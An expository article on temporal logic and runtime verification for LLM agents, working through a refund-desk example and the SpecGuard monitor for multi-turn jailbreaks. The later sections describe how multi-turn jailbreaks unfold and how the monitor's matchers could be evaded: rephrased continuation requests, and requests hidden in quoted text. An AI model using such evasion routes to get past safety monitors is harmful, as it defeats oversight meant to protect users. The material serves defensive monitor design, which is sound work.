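# Temporal logic and compositional verification for multi-agent AI systems: what formal safety proofs can and cannot establish

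## What does it mean to prove something about a system of AI agents?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to look for bugs and security holes. Many requirements concern the order of events. For example, a user must log in before reading a file, and every request must eventually get an answer. The standard language for such requirements is temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic.

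Researchers now apply these methods to AI agents. An agent here is a large language model that acts in steps by sending messages and making tool calls, which are structured requests to run an external function such as a database query or a bank transfer. Several agents can share a job, each with its own tools. But nobody wrote the rules a language model uses to pick its next step. They came out of training, and no one can simply read them off the trained network. So even when a proof is sound, readers still need to check whether it is about a formula, a saved log, a filter in front of the tools, or the agents themselves.

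### Three agents and a refund

Suppose a shop handles refunds with three agents. The front-desk agent talks to customers and passes on their requests. The policy-checking agent looks up the order and approves or refuses the refund, and it can withdraw an approval later. The payments agent can use a tool that moves money.

One run of this system produces a trace, the ordered record of its events. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the policy-checking agent approves it but revokes the approval when a fraud warning comes in. The payments agent, still acting on the earlier approval, issues the refund, and the front-desk agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

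Temporal logic operates on atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one point in the trace, rather than on the wording of these messages. Five are enough here: *request*, *approve*, *revoke*, *refund* and *notify*. Grounding means deciding from the raw data which of them are true at a step. This is easy for *refund*, because a program can check the name of the tool in the call, but it may be hard for *approve* if approvals arrive as free text. Propositions can also express conditions on amounts of money. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that supervises agents through their tool calls. It evaluates a comparison such as "the amount is within the limit" as true or false before applying the logic.

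Someone also has to decide what counts as a step, and the choice can change whether a formula is true. ContrAgent treats each agent action as one step and records the tool's reply with the call that produced it. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the call and the reply as separate steps. In *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for chatbot conversations, a step is a user message together with the model's answer.

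### Writing the rules down

Temporal logic entered computer science with Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier methods judged a program by its output when it halted. An operating system is not supposed to halt, and Pnueli wanted to state and prove things like "whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it". The paper models a system as a set of states, a starting state and a relation that gives the possible next states, and it borrows two operators, F and G, from the logic of tenses. Later versions of the logic have more. The six that matter here, each judged at some current step of a trace, are:

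- X p ("next"): p is true at the following step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- O p ("once"): p is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- p S q ("since"): q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that, up to now.

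With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", three rules for the refund desk look like this:

1. No refund without an earlier approval: G(refund → O approve).
2. No refund unless the approval still stands: G(refund → (¬revoke S approve)).
3. Every request gets an answer: G(request → F notify).

The table works out the inner parts of the formulas at each step of the run.

| Step | True proposition | O approve | ¬revoke S approve | F notify |
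| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | request | no | no | yes |
| 2 | approve | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | revoke | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | refund | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | notify | yes | no | yes |

Rules 1 and 2 can fail only at step 4, the one step with a refund, because an "if … then" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. Rule 1 holds at step 4, since an approval came earlier. Rule 2 fails because the revocation at step 3 comes between the approval and the refund. Rule 3 holds because the request at step 1 is answered at step 5. So the run that cost the shop money satisfies one reasonable reading of "no refund before approval" and violates another.

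The remaining two operators, U and X, are also easy to misuse. Writing rule 1 as (¬refund) U approve makes it too strict, because the formula also requires an approval to eventually happen. It is true of this run, but a run in which the policy-checking agent refuses and no money moves would violate it. G(refund → X notify), meaning "the customer hears right after the refund", is true in the table. Under the convention of Fu and colleagues, it would be false of the same events, because the payment tool's reply would take up the next step.

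The five propositions also don't include order numbers, so an approval for one customer would allow a refund to another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) handles this with a predicate called Before. If a call to one tool meets a first condition, an earlier call to another tool must have met a second condition. The second condition can compare the two calls, so it can require both to have the same order number.

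### Infinite runs, finite runs, and looking back

Standard linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system. A refund case ends, so LTLf suits it better, because it uses the same symbols for finite traces, which have a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that this changes what some formulas mean. At the last step, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p keeps recurring forever, but on a finite trace it means only that p is true at the last step. A requirement that the payment service always eventually comes back online would then require only that it be online when the log closes. LTLf also cannot express some properties that a programmer might expect it to, such as a trace having an even number of steps.

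Past-time LTL uses only operators about the past, such as O ("once") and S ("since"). "Once p" is true now if p is true now or "once p" was true one step ago. "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step ago. A checker therefore needs to store only the truth values from the previous step, and its memory use stays constant however long the run gets. This makes past-time LTL practical for checking running programs, and *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, by Havelund and Rosu, describes a tool built on it for this purpose at NASA.

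De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, report that past-time formulas over finite traces can express exactly what LTLf can, and that converting them to automata takes exponentially less computation than converting LTLf formulas. But translating between the two forms also takes a lot of computation, so people benefit when they write their rules about the past from the start.

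### From formula to automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state from the current state and the propositions true at the current step. Some states are marked as accepting. Every LTLf formula provably has an automaton that ends in an accepting state on exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so a short program can check whether a trace satisfies it.

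Rule 2 needs three states: "no valid approval", where the automaton starts, "valid approval", and "violated". An approval moves the automaton to "valid approval" and a revocation moves it back. A refund in "no valid approval" moves it to "violated", which it can never leave. On the five-step run, the automaton passes through "no valid approval", "valid approval", "no valid approval", "violated" and "violated". Rule 3 needs two states, "nothing pending" (accepting) and "pending" (not accepting). A request moves the automaton to "pending" and a notification moves it back.

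Such small automata are typical of short rules, but they are not guaranteed in general. Zaman and Neary (2026) build rules of this kind into a robot's planning software in *When Automata Meet Streams*, and they note that the construction is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case.

The first automaton has a dead end and the second does not because rules 2 and 3 are different kinds of property. Rule 2 is a safety property, which means that any run that violates it does so irreparably at some identifiable point, here step 4. Rule 3 is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. No unfinished run can violate it, since the answer may still come. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the word "liveness" fits finite traces badly, because a closed log without an answer does show that the rule was violated. While the run is still open, a checker for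 rule 3 needs a third verdict besides true and false.

Rules 1 and 2 both have the form "always, some statement about the past". Rosu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, proved that the safety properties are exactly the properties of this form, if any statement about the past is allowed. There are as many safety properties as real numbers, which is more than the number of formulas in any language, so most have no formula. A more practical limitation is that past-time LTL lacks the arithmetic needed to cap the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, an example found in the survey *SoK* (2026).

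### Three activities called verification

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. It uses "verification" for checks made before, during or after a run, so the word covers claims of very different strength.

Model checking tests a property against every possible run of a mathematical model. For models with finitely many states, Pnueli gave an algorithm that decides any property of the form "whenever p, eventually q". If an engineer models the payments agent as a component that issues a refund only after receiving an approval, a model checker would confirm rule 1 for all runs. It would reject rule 2 and print a counterexample much like the run in the table. But the confirmation of rule 1 depends on the engineer's description of the payments agent, and nothing in a language model's training guarantees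 that it waits for approvals. If the engineer takes the cautious alternative and lets the modelled agent make any call at any time, rule 1 fails on a run whose first event is a refund. Modelling the language model itself in full detail doesn't help either, because an exhaustive search would be infeasible with about 100,000 options at each step, which Dantas and colleagues give as the size of a typical vocabulary.

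Runtime monitoring checks one actual run instead of every possible run. The monitor reads the run as it happens, updates its automaton, and reports any violation. It can check the refund run without information about how the payments agent works, but its verdict applies only to that run. Even a thousand runs without a violation do not prove anything about the next one. *SoK* therefore treats monitoring as a complement to proofs about whole systems, which it considers impractical at present for any system that contains a large language model.

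A tool's name doesn't reliably show what it is being used for. Fu and colleagues evaluate agents with the model checker nuXmv, but the model they give it has exactly one path, the recorded run followed by an endless repetition of its final state. In their example, an agent reads a file, and the model has four points in time: the start, the call, the reply and the end. The check gives a reliable verdict on the log, which is what they want for a benchmark, but like monitoring, it covers only the recorded run.

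Enforcement changes what can happen. A gate between the payments agent and its tool runs the automaton for rule 2 on each proposed call and refuses any call that would lead to "violated". Rule 2 then holds on every run that passes through the gate, whatever the language model produces and whoever has manipulated it. ContrAgent works this way, while Xiao and colleagues use the same automaton afterwards to grade saved traces. Enforcement is the only one of the three activities that yields a statement about all future runs without a description of the agent's inner workings, but the statement covers only what goes through the gate. A gate that can only refuse calls also cannot enforce rule 3, because refusing a call does not make the front-desk agent write to the customer.

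### System, environment, property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to any verification problem: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. The verifier checks whether the system has the property in that environment, and usually gives a counterexample if it doesn't. A proof is always relative to all three inputs, so a flaw in any one of them can leave the refund desk's shop unprotected.

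Seshia and colleagues observe that in traditional applications of formal verification, the system was precisely known, such as a C program or a circuit written in a hardware language. In the refund desk, the gate is the part known most precisely. If someone later gives the payments agent a second tool that issues store credit, the theorem about refunds remains true, but value can leave the shop as store credit, which the theorem doesn't cover.

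The environment includes the customer, the order database and the fraud service. Suppose a customer can paste in a message that the grounding program records as an approval. The trace then contains *approve* and satisfies rule 2, even though the refund is fraudulent. Liveness proofs depend even more clearly on assumptions about the environment. Pnueli had to assume fair scheduling, meaning that no processor that is ready to act waits forever. Without a similar assumption, we cannot prove rule 3, because the scheduler might never give the front-desk agent a turn.

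The run in the table shows why the choice of property matters, because a verifier given rule 1 would have passed that run.

Whoever writes the proof chooses where the system ends and the environment begins. If the proof covers only the payments agent, the other two agents are part of the environment, and the proof has to assume something about what they send. An assume-guarantee contract pairs that assumption with the guarantee that depends on it. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that the policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

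## How can a rule about a conversation be checked turn by turn?

At the refund desk, a program could tell that *refund* was true by reading the name of a tool. A chatbot conversation is harder to monitor because everything in it is free text. But some attacks only become visible over several messages, since each message may look innocent on its own. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user might state a goal, get a refusal, and then coax the model into continuing.

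Li and colleagues built SpecGuard to catch such sequences. It checks a conversation against LTLf formulas one exchange, or turn, at a time. Unlike the refund rules, which described how a run should go, these formulas describe patterns that should not occur, so SpecGuard raises an alarm when an automaton reaches its accepting state.

### From text to propositions

SpecGuard has 15 atomic propositions:

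- Six are about the user's message: *harmful objective*, *execution request* (the user asks for steps or settings), *evasion tactic* (such as role-play or encoded text), *continuation* (the user asks the chatbot to go on), *intent increase* (the request becomes more specific or committed) and *objective reference* (the user points back to an earlier goal).
- Seven are about the reply: *substantive content*, *procedural detail*, *method specificity*, *action enablement* (such as a workaround), *targeted content* (harmful content about a particular person, group or claim), *partial assistance* and *effective refusal*.
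- Two are about the history: *harm context* (the conversation currently concerns a harmful goal) and *objective source* (an earlier turn established the goal that the user refers to later).

The grounding uses fixed patterns and no trained model. The program first runs 52 text matchers for patterns such as numbered instructions, quantities with units, requests to go on, and phrases of refusal. It records the words and position of each match. Six more matchers work on these records and link, for example, "do it" to a goal from an earlier turn. The program then applies a final set of conditions to determine which facts to record. To record detailed help with a harmful goal, it needs an affirmative request for action, either stated directly or linked to an earlier goal in the same risk category. The text under examination, at most three neighbouring units long, must contain a term from a harmful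 domain, a sign of a procedure, and a specific parameter or piece of code. There must also be no effective refusal.

Li and colleagues exclude 11 predicates, such as *harmful delivery*, because these state verdicts. A formula using one would only repeat the judgement of whatever program set it, and the temporal logic would add nothing. They confirmed on 5,000 random traces that adding these predicates changes no verdict. But one of the raw signals that can make *procedural detail* true is named "harmful action details delivered". This is hard to tell apart from the excluded "harmful delivery", so some of the judgement about harm still happens before any formula applies.

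### Ten forbidden patterns

Li and colleagues wrote ten formulas, drawing on safety policies and studies of jailbreaks. Several of them share a condition on the reply, which I'll abbreviate as *help*. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it is:

*help* = *substantive content* ∧ (*procedural detail* ∨ *method specificity* ∨ *action enablement* ∨ *targeted content*) ∧ ¬*effective refusal*

Four patterns need only one turn, and six need two adjacent turns.

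| Pattern | What must be true in one turn | What must be true in the next turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | harmful objective, execution request, substantive content, procedural detail, no effective refusal | – |
| P2 | harm context, substantive content, method specificity, no effective refusal | – |
| P3 | harmful objective, execution request, substantive content, action enablement or targeted content, no effective refusal | – |
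| P4 | harmful objective, evasion tactic, help | – |
| P5 | harmful objective | continuation, help |
| P6 | harmful objective | intent increase, help |
| P7 | effective refusal | continuation or objective reference, help |
| P8 | partial assistance | continuation or intent increase, help |
| P9 | objective source | continuation or objective reference, help |
| P10 | harm context, help | harm context, help |

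P5 is written F(*harmful objective* ∧ X(*continuation* ∧ *help*)). Every pattern requires some behavior from the chatbot, so a user cannot trigger an alarm just by asking for something terrible.

An automaton that detects a one-turn pattern needs only two states, "searching" and "matched". One for a two-turn pattern also needs "pending", which records that the previous turn satisfied the first half. "Matched" is permanent because later turns cannot undo a completed pattern.

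### One dialogue, step by step

T is a task the chatbot should not help with. The table shows the automaton for P5 running through a three-turn conversation and omits the two history propositions.

| Turn | What happens | True propositions | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user asks a general question and the chatbot answers it. | substantive content | searching |
| 2 | The user wants to do T and asks how. The chatbot refuses. | harmful objective, execution request, effective refusal | pending |
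| 3 | The user writes "carry on anyway". The chatbot lists steps for T. | continuation, substantive content, procedural detail | matched |

If the chatbot had refused again at turn 3, the automaton would have gone back to "searching". If the user had also restated the harmful goal, the automaton would have stayed in "pending", with turn 3 as the new first half. P7 also matches this conversation, because the chatbot helps after refusing.

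In live use, the user never sees the steps for T. SpecGuard holds each finished reply in a private buffer and advances every automaton on a copy of its state. If none reaches "matched", SpecGuard saves the new states and releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds the reply, leaves the saved trace unchanged, and applies the operator's chosen policy, such as blocking, replacement or human review. One drawback is that the user cannot read the reply while the model is writing it.

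The same automata can audit a stored conversation. Li and colleagues prove that live monitoring and auditing give the same verdict on a conversation, provided the reply in the buffer is the one in the log.

Each alarm comes with a witness. For P5, the witness would name the pattern, turns 2 and 3, the propositions that matched, and the words that made them true. It also contains fingerprints of the formula and the trace, so an auditor can detect later changes to either. Before reporting an alarm, the program replays the match and rejects any witness it cannot reproduce. Witnesses make false alarms easy to dispute, because a reviewer can see which words triggered the alarm, such as "carry on". They do not help with missed violations, which produce no witness.

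### How well does SpecGuard detect jailbreaks?

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 dialogues from three benchmarks: the Chinese and English versions of SafeDialBench, and SafeMTData. They fixed the patterns and formulas beforehand and used the same ones throughout. Recall is the share of the benchmark's positive dialogues that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative dialogues that do. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

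| Benchmark | Dialogues | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 of the best rival | F1 with P1–P4 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.759 | 0.975 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.652 | 0.899 |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.717 | 0.877 |

The baselines are four guard models, which are language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that classify text as safe or unsafe. They classified each turn separately, and a dialogue counted as flagged if any turn was classified as unsafe. Their standard interfaces work this way, but it leaves them without the context that a multi-turn jailbreak depends on. The comparison doesn't show how well they, or a stronger general-purpose model, would do if given the whole conversation.

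Thresholds also explain part of the gap. On English SafeDialBench, the guard model ShieldGemma has an F1 of only 0.173 because it flags very little at its default setting. Its AUC, which measures how well its scores separate positive from negative dialogues across all thresholds, is 0.901, compared with 0.943 for SpecGuard. SpecGuard still leads, but by much less. SafeDream might be a fairer comparison, since it does keep track of the conversation. Its published F1 is 0.901 on SafeDialBench and 0.904 on SafeMTData, but Li and colleagues copied these figures from earlier work that used a different test protocol, so they are only a rough guide.

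The last column of the table shows what temporal ordering contributes. On English SafeDialBench, the six two-turn patterns find 172 more positive dialogues but raise 14 more false alarms, increasing F1 from 0.899 to 0.942. They add 184 correct alarms and 5 false ones on SafeMTData, but only 25 and 1 on the Chinese benchmark. The propositions are the same in both conditions, so these gains come from the temporal patterns. But P1–P4 alone beat every guard model by a wide margin, so most of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models must come from its propositions and the way it combines them within a turn.

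The SafeMTData result also needs care because the benchmark labels a dialogue as positive if it comes from a particular attack method, even if the chatbot refuses in the end. SpecGuard is designed to raise an alarm only if the chatbot helps. When the chatbot refuses throughout, SpecGuard is correct under its own rules to raise no alarm, but the benchmark counts this as a miss.

A false-positive rate of 10.7% would be a serious problem in ordinary use. More than half of the benchmark dialogues are positive, but if one in a thousand ordinary conversations were a jailbreak, the same rate would produce about 107 false alarms for each jailbreak.

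The paper's threat model assumes an attacker who adapts each message to the previous replies, but the evaluation uses recorded conversations, in which nobody can react to an alarm. The appendices list the matchers, formulas and proofs but contain no experiment in which someone tries to evade SpecGuard. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers. For example, the appendix explains that the matchers skip quoted and background text in long user messages, so an attacker could try hiding a request there. The high recall figures therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the monitor, and recall could be far lower against those who do.

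### Where the correctness theorem stops

The paper's main theorem is that SpecGuard's automata correctly implement their formulas. The proof is a short induction over the turns, and there is no reason to doubt it. But the theorem is about traces, which are sequences of sets of propositions, and it does not cover the step of converting text into those propositions. Li and colleagues state this limit explicitly.

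In the example, suppose the user writes "So, step one would be?" at turn 3 instead of "carry on anyway", and no matcher recognises this as a request to continue. The chatbot lists the steps for T as before. The trace now contains only *substantive content* and *procedural detail* at turn 3. The automaton for P5 moves from "pending" back to "searching" and reports no match, which is correct because P5 is false of this trace. P7 fails to match for the same reason. If the reply gives steps without naming a specific method, P2 and the other seven don't match either, and the user gets the forbidden steps even though every automaton worked correctly.

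A correct automaton can also raise a false alarm if the matchers label a turn wrongly. Suppose the chatbot declines at turn 3 in unusual words and then lists steps for getting help from a counsellor. If the matchers miss the refusal and label the steps as harmful detail, the automaton flags a good answer.

The automata are provably right about traces, so every error in the benchmarks must have another source. The propositions may be wrong, the ten patterns may not capture what counts as a violation, or the benchmark's own label may be questionable. On English SafeDialBench, the 10.7% false alarm rate on 1,634 negative dialogues amounts to about 175 false alarms. Li and colleagues don't report how many of these come from bad grounding. They say that they evaluate missing and spurious propositions separately, but they give only results for whole conversations and no error rate for any of the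 15 propositions. They also report that all 1,652 witnesses in a replay test were reproducible, but that test used randomly generated traces and so skipped the step where grounding errors would occur.

The grounding code also does some of the temporal reasoning before the formulas are checked. None of the ten formulas refers to anything more than one turn ahead. If the user chats about the weather between turns 2 and 3 of the example, the automaton for P5 does not retain the harmful goal. P9 could still match, but only if *objective source* is true during the weather turn. The grounding code decides this by tracking whether the earlier goal is still "active". The theorem does not cover errors in this tracking. If the code drops the goal too early, the two-turn patterns may miss the violation, and if it keeps the goal too long, an innocent "go on" can look like a return to the harmful plan.

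An alternative is the past-time LTL formula F(*continuation* ∧ *help* ∧ O *harmful objective*), which matches no matter how many turns have passed since the user stated the goal. The memory would then be part of the formula, where people could inspect it and the theorem would apply. But this formula also links a request to a goal the user gave up twenty turns ago, which is the kind of loose connection Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

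The history propositions also complicate the comparison between one-turn and two-turn patterns. P2 covers a single turn, but it uses *harm context*, which summarises earlier turns, so the F1 scores for P1–P4 already reflect some memory. The benchmarks provide little evidence about long memory, because their dialogues average only about five turns.

### Other monitors and the claim to be first

Li and colleagues write that the conversational behaviour of a language model "has never itself been the object of runtime verification". This would have been uncontroversial in 2020, when *Engineering Reliable Interactions in the Reality-Artificiality Continuum* described runtime verification of natural-language interactions as "out of reach". In 2022, *RV4JaCa*, by Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, presented a monitor that controls the flow of dialogue in a multi-agent system that talks with users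 about allocating hospital beds. The monitor is meant to prevent changes of topic that could impair the agents' reasoning.

*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) monitors chatbots whose answers a developer has designed in advance. In these chatbots, a trained classifier assigns each user message to an intent, such as "add an object", and extracts details such as coordinates. The monitor receives the intents and the chatbot's actions, so it does not need to process the text. In the main example, users arrange robots and furniture on a simulated factory floor, and one rule forbids adding an object at a position that is already taken. Unlike SpecGuard's propositions, which cannot carry values, the rules can contain variables, so the monitor can store the position (3, 5) and compare it with later requests.

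When the monitor can intervene depends on the chatbot framework. With Google's Dialogflow, it sees an action before the chatbot performs it. With the open-source framework Rasa, it can only step in after a wrong action, which Gatti and colleagues accepted because it kept the installation simple. They report that the monitor "always works as expected" in their correctness tests, but they measure only response times, on a conversation of 12 messages. They leave chatbots that generate their own text to future work.

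TemporalGuard, introduced by Cohen and colleagues in *Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations* (2026), is closer to SpecGuard and is among the works that *SoK* surveys. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which checks the plans of tool-using agents, briefly describes TemporalGuard as using past-time temporal logic to enforce constraints on a conversation up to the current moment. So at each turn TemporalGuard looks back over the whole conversation, whereas SpecGuard's formulas span two turns and rely on the history propositions for anything older.

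The broad claim to be first looks wrong even without counting TemporalGuard. *RvLLM*, from 2025, checks the outputs of language models against constraints that domain experts write. *Grounded Continuation*, subtitled *A Linear-Time Runtime Verifier for LLM Conversations*, is from May 2026, and the SpecGuard paper must be later because it cites work from June. Li and colleagues cite none of these, nor the work on rule-based chatbots.

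Their narrower claim, that nobody had written a set of formal specifications for multi-turn jailbreaks before, is better supported. The factory chatbot has nothing to do with jailbreaks, *RvLLM* is about domain knowledge, and Nikolaou and colleagues mention no jailbreak patterns in their description of TemporalGuard.

### Patterns, classifiers or language models?

All of these monitors need some way to get from text to propositions, and for conversations there is no perfect option.

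Fixed patterns always give the same result for the same text, which several of SpecGuard's proofs assume. They also need little computing power. Processing a turn took 13.8 milliseconds on average on an ordinary Apple processor, with four worker processes and no graphics card. However, SpecGuard's patterns exist only for Chinese and English, and whoever writes them has to anticipate how people will phrase things.

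A language model could probably recognise "So, step one would be?" as a request to continue, even if nobody had listed the phrase. But labelling turns this way requires a model call for each one, and the same text may not always get the same label. The attacker's message is also input to the labelling model, so the attacker can try to manipulate the labeller as well as the chatbot. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that language models acting as judges are vulnerable to text optimised to mislead them.

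A related task in the same paper gives a rough idea of error rates. Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, 97 user prompts from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The model had to work out which actions with lasting effects, such as sending a message, each task required. It got the set exactly right for 85 prompts (87.6%), but for only 75% of the banking tasks. All of its proposals used permitted names and passed the program's validity checks, so those checks caught none of the errors.

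Labelling messages in a conversation could be easier or harder than this, and newer models may do better. But small error rates add up over a conversation. If a labeller got each turn completely right 87.6% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would label a whole five-turn conversation correctly only about half the time. Many of the errors wouldn't affect the verdict, but some would.

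A monitor can also check how confident the classifier is in its labels. One rule that Gatti and colleagues check requires this confidence to exceed 60% for every message. The rule catches messages labelled with low confidence, but not those labelled wrongly with high confidence.

A more thorough approach comes from Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*. They replace each yes-or-no proposition with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour, s against, and a constant W that is often set to 2, these are:

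- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

Herd and colleagues have robots and vehicles with noisy sensors in mind, but the same arithmetic would work for messages. If six out of eight labellers say that a message is a request to continue, belief is 0.6, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.2 each. The temporal operators then combine such opinions over time, and the user chooses the thresholds at which "eventually" counts as satisfied or "always" as violated. This reveals doubt only when the labellers disagree. If all eight share a blind spot and miss the request, disbelief rises to 0.8, and the monitor reports the wrong result with high confidence.

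Another option, older and simpler, is to allow a third truth value. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues monitor past-time formulas on recordings that capture values but not their exact times. They use a three-valued logic because such a recording sometimes cannot settle whether a formula is true. A conversation monitor could treat an ambiguous message in the same way. But a chatbot has to answer the user at some point, so the operator would still need to decide what happens to a buffered reply when the verdict is "unknown".

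## What can a monitor conclude before the run is over?

A monitor may have to return "unknown" even when every proposition is labelled correctly. Suppose the refund desk has paid a customer but has not yet confirmed the refund. Whether the run satisfies "every refund is eventually confirmed" depends on messages that have not been sent. LTL is defined over infinite traces, so it gives no verdict on the run so far. LTLf treats the latest step as the last one, so under LTLf the rule is violated now but satisfied once the desk sends the confirmation.

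### Three verdicts, then four

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, evaluate an unfinished run by considering every infinite way it could continue. The verdict is:

- true if every continuation satisfies the formula,
- false if no continuation satisfies it,
- inconclusive otherwise.

The monitor reports "true" or "false" as soon as the run so far justifies it, and that verdict is final. But many useful rules stay inconclusive for a long time. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, therefore splits the inconclusive verdict in two. The verdict is "presumably true" if the run would satisfy the rule by stopping now, and "presumably false" otherwise.

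The table applies the four verdicts to the refund run. It covers rules 1 and 2 from the refund desk and adds a third, G(refund → F notify).

| Step | Event | No refund without an earlier approval | No refund unless the approval still stands | Every refund is eventually confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | request | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |
| 2 | approve | true | presumably true | presumably true |
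| 3 | revoke | true | presumably true | presumably true |
| 4 | refund | true | false | presumably false |
| 5 | notify | true | false | presumably true |

The first rule is settled at step 2, before any money moves. One approval satisfies it permanently, so the shop could switch off that monitor then, even though the fraud warning has not yet arrived. The last rule never gets a final verdict because, whatever has happened so far, the desk could still confirm every refund, or it could issue another and never confirm it to the customer.

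The word "presumably" in a verdict does not express a probability. The verdict at step 4 is "presumably false" even if the front-desk agent always writes to the customer at the next step. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses a light that flashes on and off forever and the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, yet the presumptive verdict changes each time the light turns on or off.

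Agent sessions usually end, and any open verdicts then become final. In ContrAgent, a contract stays "active" while its required response is missing and changes to "fail" if the session ends before the response arrives. Xiao and colleagues prove that live checking and a later audit find the same failures if the guarantee is a safety property and the contract's assumption held. If a required confirmation is missing, the live checker never detects a permanent violation, and only the audit reports a failure. Someone also has to decide when a session is over, which is not obvious for an agent that serves customers around the clock.

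### Which rules can a monitor settle?

A monitor can refute Rule 2 but never confirm it. One bad refund violates the rule, but after any number of good ones the next could still be bad. One message confirms "the customer eventually hears from the shop" (F notify), but no amount of silence refutes it while the run is open.

A monitor can never confirm or refute "the payment service is online infinitely often" (G F online), because after any finite record of outages and recoveries, the service could still keep recovering or go down permanently. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

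Researchers call a property monitorable if watching a run can lead to a final verdict on it, but they disagree about how strict the definition should be. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run "ugly" if no further events could produce a final verdict, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly runs. Amjad and colleagues compare this with a weaker definition, which requires only that some finite run gives a final verdict. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

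The difference matters for a rule like "either the second event is a login, or the payment service is online infinitely often". A login as the second event confirms the rule, so it is monitorable in the weak sense. If the second event is anything else, the monitor can never reach a verdict, however long it runs.

All safety properties are monitorable under both definitions, and so are some other properties. One example is the combined rule "the customer eventually hears from the shop, and no refund goes out unless the approval still stands". It isn't a safety property, because the shop can violate it by staying silent forever, with no identifiable moment of violation. A monitor is still worth running because it can catch a bad refund. But even under the stricter definition, a monitor for a monitorable property may never reach a final verdict. If the desk always follows rule 2, the monitor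 for that rule will output "presumably true" forever.

### Adding a deadline

A deadline turns "every refund is eventually confirmed" into a rule that a monitor can refute. With a limit of two steps, the formula becomes:

G(refund → (notify ∨ X notify ∨ X X notify))

The rule that a refund must be confirmed by the second step after it is a safety property, because later steps cannot undo a violation. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for an agent in a text-based cooking game. The agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. If it does not, an auditor must report a violation at the fourth step and not before.

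Every run that meets the deadline satisfies the original rule, but so do some runs that miss it. If a customer's confirmation arrives at the third step, the monitor reports a violation even though the rule was satisfied. A longer limit causes fewer of these false alarms but delays the real ones. Choosing the limit requires knowledge of the business, because the original rule doesn't specify one.

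A monitor also needs some memory to check deadlines. If one notification covers all pending refunds, an automaton for a limit of k steps needs k + 2 states: one for "nothing pending", one for "violated", and k to record how long the oldest pending refund has waited. If each order needs its own confirmation, the monitor needs a separate count for each pending order.

A bigger problem is that counting steps doesn't measure time. If the payments agent issues a refund and then the whole system hangs, no further step arrives, so a deadline measured in steps never expires, even though this is the failure the shop wanted to catch. The monitor needs a clock that runs independently of the agents. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to a logic with real time and show how to build monitors for it, although the construction is considerably more complicated.

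### Rules about more than one run

A monitor cannot check some requirements even with a complete record of one run. One example is the rule that a chatbot's reply must not depend on another user's secret. Suppose a customer asks how long delivery will take, and the chatbot says three days. If changing only another customer's stored address would have changed the answer to five days, the chatbot is leaking information about that address. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs, so a monitor that reads only one of them cannot find it.

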